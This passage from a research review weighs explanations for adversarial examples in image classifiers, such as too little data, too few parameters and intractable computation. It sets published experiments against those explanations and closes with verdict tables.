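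The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the way the ratio is measured partly produces it. An ordinary network needs only a faint change to a noise image before it confidently assigns the image to a class, so the samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of untouched noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the network's 3,060. A robust network requires larger changes, which push the samples towards similar patterns and lower the ratio. The ratio would therefore tend to fall as robustness rises even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

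Even if dimension could be measured perfectly, a correlation between dimension and robust accuracy across robustly trained networks wouldn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training changes many things at once, including the curvature of the loss and the distance to the decision boundary, and it could lower the dimension as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of these networks was trained to reduce the dimension. Training a network to do so without attacked images, and then measuring its robust accuracy, would test the hypothesis directly. Comparing the classes within a single network would also test it directly, since the training is the same for all of them. Salvatore and colleagues found large differences in dimension between classes, but compared dimension with robust accuracy only across networks.

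### Verdicts

| Account | Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, gradients and concentration | Larger images need less change per pixel | Confirmed, but shared | Error fell from 64 to 400 pixels in all three collections |
| Linearity | Vulnerability grows in proportion to n | Failed | Error fell at most about 340-fold, against a predicted 1,500-fold |
| Gradients | Vulnerability grows in proportion to √n | Partly confirmed | Holds for enlarged CIFAR-10 under tiny attacks; rates vary widely on real photographs |
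| Gradients | Averaging layers remove the growth | Partly confirmed | They made networks more robust, but less than predicted |
| Concentration | The extra cost of a targeted attack shrinks | Partly confirmed | Held in two of three collections, though real images violate the theorem's assumption |
| Perceptual manifolds | Robust networks have lower-dimensional class sets | Partly confirmed | Held across 18 networks, by a measure that partly reflects robustness itself |
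| Perceptual manifolds | Lowering the dimension makes a network robust | Untested | Nobody has trained a network to do this |

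## Did more training data help, as the sample-complexity account predicted?

When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged photographs, the slopes of the loss grew with image size on test images but not on training images, as one would expect if the networks had seen too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had offered such a shortage as an explanation for adversarial examples in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They proposed that robust classification has a much higher sample complexity than ordinary classification, meaning that a learner needs many more examples to reach the same standard.

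### One example or several

The main model has two classes, and each input is a vector of d numbers. One class has mean θ, a vector of Euclidean length √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The other class has mean −θ. Each example is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise in every entry, with a standard deviation σ that can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The learner takes one labelled example, reverses its signs if it comes from the second class, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

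With d = 3,072, σ = 4, and every entry of θ equal to 1 or −1, each entry of an example has the correct sign only 60% of the time. But there are 3,072 entries, so the one-example classifier is wrong on fewer than one new input in 1,000.

This classifier is much easier to attack. Its weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 3.3, so by the εmn formula an attacker with a budget of 0.3 per entry can shift the score by about 3,030. The average score of a new input is 3,072, so the attack succeeds about half the time. A classifier that used θ itself as its weights would lose only 922 points to the same attack and would almost never fail. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, which brings the error under attack down to about 0.2%.

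Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for small budgets, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, and that no method can succeed with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d. For 3,072 inputs, √d is about 55. The number of examples required can be very different from 55 because of the factor ε² and the unknown constants, as the four examples above show. The theorem can therefore be used to predict how the requirement grows with dimension, but not how many photographs a network needs.

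### Why the limit holds for every learner

The proof treats θ as random. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a list z, found by averaging the sign-corrected examples and shrinking the result towards zero. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs from the first class are scattered around z, and those from the second class are scattered in the same way around −z. An attacker who subtracts z from every input of the first class and adds z to every input of the second centres both classes on zero. The learner then has no way to tell them apart, so any classifier is wrong on half of the inputs on average.

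This attack is within the budget if no entry of z is larger than ε. The entries are typically about √(n/(σ² + n)) in size, which is small until n is comparable to σ², which grows as √d. A small perturbation is therefore enough because the learner doesn't know θ precisely, and only more examples or prior knowledge can reduce that uncertainty. Schmidt and colleagues say that a method with good built-in assumptions about images might escape the limit, and that real images might be less noisy than the model's data.

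The proof uses the same perturbation for a whole class of inputs and for every learner, so it also explains why adversarial examples carry over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported this in 2013, so the account fits a known fact.

### An exception for black-and-white images

At the time, networks for MNIST digits could already keep about 90% accuracy under large L-infinity attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues therefore studied a second model, in which every entry is 1 or −1 and matches the class pattern with a probability slightly above one half. As in the first model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but linear classifiers need on the order of √d examples to be robust, and they can't be robust at all once the allowed perturbation exceeds a small size. But a learner can first round each entry to 1 or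 −1, which removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so the model implies that rounding them should reduce the number of training examples a robust network needs. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a digit network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer examples. Even without adversarial training, it came close to the best published results at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take intermediate values. Mądry and colleagues had already seen robust digit networks learn similar filters by themselves, so the prediction was not entirely blind.

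Rounding is strongly nonlinear but flat around each permitted value. Goodfellow and colleagues had this combination in mind when they hoped that deep networks could be robust.

### The gap that prompted the theory

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained Wide ResNet correctly classified nearly all of its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. Schmidt and colleagues present this gap as the motivation for their study, so their account explains a result that was already known rather than predicting it.

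They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers, which include more than 600,000 training images. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Reaching, say, 80% robust accuracy can never take fewer examples than reaching 80% ordinary accuracy, because a network that classifies an input correctly under attack also classifies it correctly without one. Only the size of the difference in examples needed could have turned out otherwise.

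The account's main prediction was about what nobody had yet tried on CIFAR-10: adversarial training with many more images should raise robust accuracy.

### Half a million more photographs

Labelled photographs are expensive, but in 2019 four groups independently proposed using unlabelled ones. Robustness requires a network to classify an image the same way after small changes to it, and researchers can check this without knowing the correct label. Ordinary classifiers can also supply approximate labels, because they are accurate on unaltered images even when they aren't robust.

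Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that a learner in the Gaussian model needs only as many labels for robust classification as for ordinary classification, and that unlabelled inputs can supply all the extra data that robustness requires. Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, reached the same conclusion up to constant factors, as did *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019).

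Carmon and colleagues then tested the idea on photographs. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. From that collection they selected 500,000 more pictures that seemed to belong to the ten classes, leaving out near-copies of test images. They labelled these pictures using a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. They then adversarially trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a network 28 layers deep and ten times the standard width, on all 550,000 images. It kept 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255, while the same architecture trained on only the original 50,000 images kept 54.1%. To reach 54.1%, they had to stop training early, before robust overfitting set in, but this overfitting did not occur with the extra images.

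SVHN allowed a cleaner test because its extra images come with true labels, which the researchers could use or withhold. The accuracy under attack in the table is for adversarially trained networks and an attack budget of 4/255. The last column is for networks trained without attacks.

| SVHN training set | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% | 96.6% |
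| The same plus 531,000 unlabelled | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| The same plus 531,000 labelled | 86.4% | 98.2% |

The true labels added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10. Adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. Some labels were still needed, but not many. In another experiment by Carmon and colleagues, training with 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels plus the unlabelled images gave better robust accuracy than training with all 50,000 labels alone.

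In the SVHN results, extra data also raised robust accuracy far more than ordinary accuracy, by 11.1 points against 1.6, but the ordinary network had much less room to improve. With true labels, the extra data removed 47% of the ordinary network's errors and 45% of the errors under attack, which are nearly equal proportions. Without labels, it removed 15% and 43%. The distinctive finding is therefore that robust training can use unlabelled images so well, since almost any theory of learning would predict that more data helps.

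The Gaussian model also predicts the size of the effect badly. In the version that Carmon and colleagues use, ordinary accuracy takes n₀ examples and robust accuracy takes roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, with ε below one half. This factor shrinks as the ordinary task gets harder. Ordinary networks probably need at least 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to get two thirds of the answers right, the standard that defines n₀. With n₀ = 1,000 and d = 3,072, the factor is below 1, so the model, taken literally, would not have predicted that robustness needs extra data on CIFAR-10.

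### Photographs that never existed

The account ran into a more serious difficulty in 2021, when *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues) replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images. The best generator was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. It was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images labelled the generated ones, and adversarial training followed as before. The figures give accuracy under attack at 8/255.

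| Network | No generated images | 1 million | 100 million, with longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

The larger network had previously reached 65.87% with additional real photographs, so it did at least as well with generated images. The earlier result used an older training recipe, so this comparison doesn't show that generated images are better. The last column reflects two changes, because those networks also trained for five times as many passes as the ones in the middle column. The attacks were stronger than those Carmon and colleagues used, so results can be reliably compared only within each paper.

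Better generators helped further. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.69% using only generated images from a newer diffusion model, 4.58 points above the previous best result. However, comparing record holders doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

A generator computes its pictures from its training images and random numbers, so it can't add information about the world that those images lack. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every procedure that starts from a given set of examples, including training a generator and then learning from its output. In the Gaussian model with an unknown θ, a million samples drawn from a Gaussian fitted to four examples would only reproduce the error in the estimate of θ from those four. If a limit of this kind had kept networks at 57% robust accuracy, generated images could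 not have raised it.

Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, and that this could be a fundamental reason why robust accuracy was stuck at 47%. Robust accuracy has since risen by more than 20 points without any photographs from outside the dataset. A shortage of data may still limit robust accuracy, but the limit is higher than the performance of networks in 2018 suggested.

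### What the generated images contribute

Extra images of almost any kind might act as regularisation by keeping a network from memorising its training set. That would explain why robust overfitting disappeared when Carmon and colleagues added photographs. Gowal and colleagues found some support for this with deliberately bad images. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each CIFAR-10 class and sampled a million extremely blurry images. Adding these images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points when real images made up 80% of each training batch.

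But 0.93 points is a small part of the diffusion model's 6.29, and other generic remedies did no better. Carmon and colleagues tried Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, and AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of distortions. Cutout recovered some of the accuracy lost to overfitting, but less than stopping early did, and AutoAugment recovered none. When they replaced their selected photographs with random ones that rarely showed any of the ten classes, the gain was negligible, but it was close to its full size when about 80% of the images were relevant. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) reports substantial gains from cheaply collected images outside the original dataset, but the extra images apparently need some connection with the task.

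Gowal and colleagues attribute the gains to generated images that are both realistic and different from the training set. For each generated image, they looked for the most similar one among equal samples of training images, test images and other generated images. Of the diffusion model's images, 29% were closest to a training image and 29% to a test image. With mixup, a common method that blends pairs of training images, 90% were closest to a training image and 4% to a test image. The generator StyleGAN2 scored better than the diffusion model on standard measures of image quality, but networks trained with its images were less robust, with 58.17% robust accuracy against 60.73%. The closest matches to its images were slightly less evenly spread across the three groups.

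They also worked out conditions under which generated images would be as good as real ones for training a network of unlimited size. The ordinary classifier must label realistic images correctly, the generator must not produce images that are adversarial for that classifier, and every kind of realistic image must have some chance of appearing. The third condition explains why even blurry samples can help a little. The quality of the generator matters more for a smaller network, which has less capacity to use on unrealistic images. In practice, the first condition did not have to be fully met. The Wide ResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15% when the classifier that labelled the images was only 74.47% accurate.

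This suggests that the original 50,000 photographs held more information about robust classification than adversarial training alone could extract. A generator and an ordinary classifier extract some of it and pass it on as millions of labelled images, and the network must learn to give the same answer when any of them is slightly altered. The generator's design may also contribute assumptions about what images look like, a kind of prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues said could get around their bound. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) reports a result that fits either explanation. Training classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images improved robustness beyond what the model's synthetic images provided, so diffusion models can help in ways other than enlarging the training set.

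Generated images helped much less on ImageNet, where 5 million of them raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy at 4/255 from 44.44% to 45.30%. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs, so data may be less scarce there. But generating large, varied photographs is also harder, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### How few examples could be enough?

Bubeck and colleagues approached the shortage from the other side. Suppose a robust classifier with error δ exists somewhere in a list of N candidates. The learner can test every candidate on the training examples, count a mistake whenever any permitted perturbation fools it, and keep the candidate with the fewest mistakes. They proved that the chosen classifier will probably have a robust error of at most δ + δ′ if the number of examples is at least a constant times

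((δ + δ′)/δ′²) · ln N

Because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N, it stays manageable even when N is enormous. They extended the result to continuous families of distributions, including those that neural-network generators of limited size can approximate. For the Gaussian model, they note that the hard cases amount to about 2^d possible distributions, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

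The result of Bubeck and colleagues rules out only sample requirements that grow exponentially, so it is compatible with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, who prove that robust learning takes at least about √d examples where ordinary learning takes one. A number of examples that counts as "few" in learning theory can still be a lot of photographs to collect. With N = 2^3,072, δ = 1% and δ′ = 1%, the formula gives about 430,000 examples times the constant. With δ′ = 10%, it gives about 23,000 times the constant. The size of the CIFAR-10 training set lies between these two figures.

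The method is also useless in practice, because it would have to test about 10^925 candidates. The theorem shows that robustness can be possible even when data is scarce, but not whether any feasible algorithm can achieve it with so little data. The experiments with generators give the theorem's conclusion some practical support, since better use of the same photographs brought large gains. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes a method that needs less computation, but only for a special case. If a learner can already produce slightly robust classifiers, repeated rounds of training on unlabelled inputs can increase robustness, with an accurate but fragile classifier supplying the labels.

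### When more data hurt

Some theoretical results seem to contradict the account directly. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved that extra data can widen the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models in Gaussian and binary settings much like those of Schmidt and colleagues. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more data can help adversarially trained models generalise, hurt them, or produce double descent, where the error falls, rises and then falls again.

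However, the gap that Chen and colleagues measured is in errors on clean test data. They proved that with more data an adversarially trained model may fall further behind an ordinary one on unattacked inputs, but not that it becomes easier to attack. This is plausibly because adversarial training teaches a linear model to ignore any feature whose average differs between the classes by less than the attacker could change it. Many such features are still useful when nobody attacks, and with more data the model learns to discard them more reliably. In the image experiments, clean accuracy was higher with more data. The network that Carmon and colleagues trained on 550,000 images had 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 84.5% for their early-stopped network.

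### Does a lack of data cause the vulnerability?

All of the gains above came from adversarial training, so they show that the amount of data limits how well adversarial training works. The claim that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they have seen too few images is a separate one. Schmidt and colleagues made both claims. They suggested that robust classifiers are hard to train at least partly because of sample complexity, and they conjectured that current models are vulnerable because they fail to generalise.

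In the Gaussian model behind the sample-complexity account, a learner can become robust without ever seeing an attacked example. It only averages its data, and with enough data the average is robust. If real networks worked the same way, ordinary training on more photographs should make them more robust.

Carmon and colleagues ran that test as a control. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 in the ordinary way on the same 550,000 images that had given 62.5% robust accuracy with adversarial training. It classified 96.4% of clean test images correctly, but none of those attacked at 8/255. Adversarial training on just the original 50,000 images, one-eleventh of the data, gave 54.1% robust accuracy.

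A score of zero can hide a small improvement, because the nearest errors might have moved slightly farther away while staying within the perturbation budget. We also can't rule out that a vastly larger collection would raise the score where 550,000 images did not. But CLIP learned from thousands of times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains, and the networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues built on it still misclassified faintly perturbed images. Whatever makes ordinary networks fragile, their training objective matters more than the number of examples.

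### Verdicts

| Account | Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | More images make adversarial training more effective | Confirmed, but shared | CIFAR-10 at 8/255: from 54.1% to 62.5% with the same architecture |
| Too little data | The extra images hardly need labels | Confirmed | SVHN at 4/255: 86.0% without the extra labels, 86.4% with them |
| Too little data | Thresholding reduces the data needed for nearly binary images | Confirmed | Large effect on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, as the binary model implies |
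| Too little data | CIFAR-10 is too small for robust accuracy far above 47% | Failed | 66.10% and then 70.69% without outside photographs |
| Too little data | Ordinary training becomes robust with enough data | Failed | 0% robust accuracy after training on 550,000 images |

The last verdict applies to the amounts of data that researchers have tried.

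## Do larger models and more computation bring robustness?

Extra photographs made adversarial training more effective but left ordinarily trained networks as fragile as before. Sébastien Bubeck, working with different co-authors, has proposed two other shortages that could explain the fragility. Networks may have too few parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, or finding a robust classifier may take more computation than is available.

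### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned the idea about parameters into a theorem about smooth functions. Take a two-class classifier that outputs a score f(x), ideally +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Its Lipschitz constant, L, is the greatest rate at which the score changes between any two inputs:

L = max |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

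If an image has a score of 1 and the classifier switches class at 0, no perturbation with an L2 length below 1/L can change the answer.

Suppose there are n training examples, each a list of d numbers, and the labels contain some noise that nobody could predict from the inputs. The theorem covers every function with p parameters that matches the training labels more closely than the noise level, which takes some memorising of the noise. With high probability, any such function has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

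√(nd/p)

Matching n labels takes about n parameters, but matching them with a small, fixed L takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The lower bound on L is about 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, 5 for one with 6 million, and 1 for one with 154 million. These figures are rough orders of magnitude because they leave out an unknown constant, logarithmic factors, and a factor for how far the training error falls below the noise level.

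The proof relies on isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every input. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. A function with a small L can't be near +1 on a good share of the inputs and near −1 on another, so it outputs at least one of the two labels with probability only about e^(−d/L²). The chance that it matches all n labels is therefore about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them matches all the labels is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

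Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters can be enough. If the training inputs are far apart, as random points on a high-dimensional sphere are, a function can fit them by placing a smooth bump at each input, with the label as its height. For CIFAR-10, this would mean storing 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers with one label each, which takes 50,000 × 3,073 parameters. The resulting function is smooth and fits every training label, but it outputs zero for any input far from all the training images, so it can't classify new photographs.

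### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives only a minimum size, so a network above it may still be fragile. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) stresses that the original law predicts only that a smooth fit with nd parameters may exist. Even if one does, training might not find it.

A large Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee adversarial examples near most images, because the constant depends only on the function's steepest point in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data even though its squared slope, averaged over inputs, is exponentially small. A small network could in principle be flat around nearly every new image and steep only in a few places.

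The theorem's assumption of isoperimetry is another difficulty, because the small-image datasets that researchers have measured concentrate very little. The theorem does allow mixtures of several concentrated distributions and data on some curved lower-dimensional surfaces. But Bubeck and Sellke say that under a weaker form of concentration they could prove only a bound of n√d/p. For CIFAR-10, this would lower the threshold from 154 million parameters to about 2.8 million.

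Later papers have removed several other restrictions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* covers the L-infinity norm as well as L2, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers classifiers with several output scores and training examples that are not independent. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), a bound of order n^(1/d) also holds for data without isoperimetry, but for CIFAR-10 this is about 1.004, which rules out almost nothing.

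The assumption about noise matters most for practice, because the bound doesn't apply to a network that doesn't memorise its noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training early and cite an experiment in which this improved robustness. Extra training data also made adversarially trained networks more robust, even though the bound, √(nd/p), grows with the size of the training set, n, which seems to make a smooth fit harder. The same reasoning resolves this apparent conflict, because a network has fewer chances to memorise each image in a large training set.

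### The estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The robust accuracy of those networks rose from roughly 10%, the same as guessing, to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters and about 95% at around 3 million.

With 60,000 digits of 784 pixels each, nd is 47 million, far more than the number of parameters these networks had. Bubeck and Sellke therefore replaced d with an effective dimension, reasoning that digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives a minimum of about 1 million to 10 million parameters. They call the comparison "highly speculative" but note that this estimate comes closer than the roughly 10,000 given by the classical rule of one parameter per equation.

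However, the networks at the transition were at most a fifth of the predicted minimum size. The missing constant or a different effective dimension could easily explain that gap, so the comparison was unlikely to refute the law. The digit results were also four years old by then.

Bubeck and Sellke forecast how large robust ImageNet models would need to be. They took 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each, reduced the dimension by a factor of about 100, and concluded that good robust models would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

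This estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension and number of images assumed. One study that they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the minimum to 560 million. They warn that such estimates may not suit their theorem, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Most robustness researchers also use a smaller ImageNet training set, with about 1.28 million images. Using both figures would lower the minimum to about 50 million, which robust networks had already exceeded in 2021.

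### What happened when robust networks grew

Larger networks have generally gained more from adversarial training. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 was just under three percentage points higher than that of a WideResNet-28-10, whether or not the training data included a million generated images.

But the gain depended on how the larger network was trained. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), a large ImageNet network, XCiT-L12, did slightly better than its medium-sized version against a ten-step attack (52.22% compared with 51.50%), but its robust accuracy in the final evaluation was a disappointing 43.78%. Retraining it with a two-step FGSM attack raised this to 47.60%, above the medium-sized network's result. Small design changes can matter too. Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*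 (2023) that robustness improved significantly when they replaced the first stage of a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied size more systematically. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, varying the quality of the images as well as their number. They then fitted the test loss under attack with a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

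loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Image quality affects B and E. The fitted formula predicted the losses for two sets of generated images not used in the fit.

It implied that the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its computing budget and had trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8, which is deeper but half as wide and has 79 million parameters. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

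The threshold of 154 million parameters lies between the sizes of these two networks, and the smaller one was more robust. This shows that nd, calculated from the original dataset, is a poor guide to the size a robust network needs. It doesn't refute the universal law, because both networks trained on many more than 50,000 images and probably didn't fit them below the noise level.

### A ceiling near 90%

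With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 that reached 73.71% accuracy under attack. The fitted formula predicts that this accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and generated images as good as real ones. Getting there would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best network took more than 10^21, so a billion-fold increase would gain about 16 points, or less than 2 points for each tenfold increase.

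To find out why accuracy might level off, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three of them labelled these images and then the originals. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked images right, 25 points lower than their accuracy on the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, got 44% of the attacked images right. If people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

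Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four labellers, including GPT-4, recognised the original class. In 39% of these, the attacked image looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Attacks on ordinary networks at 8/255 hardly ever do this. To fool a robust network, however, an attacker has to change features that people also use, so the original label may no longer describe the picture. Counting such images as errors understates robust accuracy. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy was 79.49% and human accuracy was 96.46%.

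The match between the predicted ceiling and the human figure is suggestive, but the two measure different things. The people saw images designed to fool a network rather than them, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robust accuracy. A more robust network would also face different attacks, which could change the share of invalid images. The ceiling is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude of computation, and the human figure comes from three members of the research team.

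### The best results so far

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all the robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. As of July 2026, the leader on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 75.28% robust accuracy, almost 8 points above Zhang and Sun's limit for certified accuracy. This model was another WideResNet-94-16, with a modification called MeanSparse that makes a network's internal features sparser after training. The ImageNet leader at 4/255 had 62.12% robust accuracy. Both classified clean images less accurately than the best ordinary networks, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

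Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a higher ImageNet result, not listed on the leaderboard, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They adversarially trained a vision transformer with 1 billion parameters on more than 1 billion images. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with one-step attacks, then finished with a short phase on full-sized images with three-step attacks. The network reached 71.0% at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. The largest earlier robust models had about 200 million parameters, but the training set was also much larger this time, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from model size.

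Their network has a tenth of the lowest parameter count that Bubeck and Sellke estimated for ImageNet. It counts against the estimate only if 71.0% is enough to make it a "good" robust model, a term Bubeck and Sellke never defined.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied large-scale adversarial training to CLIP. Earlier researchers had briefly fine-tuned a finished CLIP model on attacked images. Training from scratch on attacked web images gave about 20 points more robust accuracy on ImageNet than the previous best models.

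### Size without adversarial training

If a lack of parameters made ordinary networks fragile, larger ones should resist attacks better without any special training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 13.4 points lower with ten times the parameters and 3.2 points lower with ten times the training data. These results seem to fit the prediction, but the models with more parameters also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap.

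However, their attacks were visible changes, such as geometric masks, blur and other corruptions, and drawings or paintings of the same objects. None of the attacks used the model's gradient to choose the change. The most resistant model was the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images. The attacks fooled it only 10.3% of the time.

DINOv2 did much worse against small perturbations chosen with the gradient. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked its small version with PGD at 3/255, less than half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Its accuracy at naming the objects in photographs fell from 94.89% to 0%. They also attacked three sizes of DINOv2 at finding matching photographs, and all three scored below 1.6%. The small version had scored 84.46% on the same measure without an attack.

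Salvatore and colleagues found a similar weakness in CLIP. The set of images that CLIP matched strongly to a string of meaningless letters had about as many dimensions as the set it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom". As with their CIFAR-10 networks, this measure probably reflects the weakness rather than explaining it.

Larger size has therefore helped in some cases but has not made models robust in general. Adversarial training on MNIST needed some minimum capacity to work, and larger networks generally benefited more from it when the training suited them. Without adversarial training, larger networks have been more resistant to visible changes but not to small adversarial ones.

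### When robust learning is intractable

The account that Bubeck and colleagues proposed in 2018 concerns the computation needed to find a robust classifier, not the classifier's size. Proving that no fast algorithm exists for a task is very difficult, so they used a restricted model of computation, the statistical query model. In this model, a learner can only choose a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receive the function's average over all the data, to within a small error τ. It can't look at individual examples.

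The restriction to statistical queries still allows common learning methods. Gradient descent qualifies because it adjusts each parameter according to an average over the training examples, and logistic regression and support vector machines also qualify. With real data, a learner can estimate one such average to within τ from roughly 1/τ² examples.

Bubeck and colleagues construct a hard task by starting with random Gaussian noise in d dimensions and choosing a hidden subspace with far fewer dimensions. The two classes follow different patterns that are far apart within this subspace, so anyone who knows the subspace can classify inputs robustly. But many of the patterns' moments (the mean, the variance and averages of higher powers) are chosen to match those of Gaussian noise, so a query that doesn't already point along the hidden subspace gets almost the same answer for both classes. They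 prove that a learner needs exponentially many queries in d, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

If robustness isn't required, however, a simple linear classifier can learn the full task. Such a task can be built, for example, by adding to each input a number whose sign reveals the class but whose size is smaller than the perturbation budget. A learner that relies on this number makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can reverse its sign in every input. An earlier theorem by the same authors shows that a modest number of examples is enough in principle to identify a robust classifier, so robust learning is out of reach only because of the computation it requires.

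The proof doesn't cover algorithms that don't use statistical queries, such as nearest-neighbour classification, but Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too. The only problems they know of that are exponentially hard for statistical-query algorithms but easy for some other algorithm involve solving linear equations over finite number systems.

None of this shows that photographs resemble the constructed task. Nobody has identified a hidden subspace in natural images whose moments match those of noise, and the theorem doesn't specify how much computation a particular dataset should require. A highly robust classifier trained on a dataset of photographs with little computation would refute the account for that dataset. Failure to find one can't confirm the account, because researchers may not have found the right algorithm. Human vision doesn't refute it, because evolution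 may have used far more computation to produce human vision than any training run has used.

Slow progress is therefore consistent with the computational account but doesn't support it. CIFAR-10 robust accuracy rose from 46% in 2017 to 75% in 2024, and scaling laws predict that further gains will take an enormous amount of computation. But those laws describe WideResNets and one family of training methods, so another method might need less computation for the same gains. Several of the past gains, including that of the record-beating network with 79 million parameters, came from better methods rather than more computation. This slightly favours the possibility that the right algorithm is still missing. If attacks make about 7% of the test images invalid, part of the remaining gap is unrelated to computation.

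A fairer test would vary d, as the theorem does. Researchers could measure how much computation it takes to reach a fixed robust accuracy as the number of relevant dimensions grows, while keeping the ordinary task equally easy. Exponential growth across many training methods would be evidence for the account. Bartoldson and colleagues kept d fixed at 3,072, so their curves can't show whether the required computation grows exponentially with d.

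### Verdicts

| Account | Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Larger networks gain more from adversarial training | Confirmed, but shared | Gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the training suited the network |
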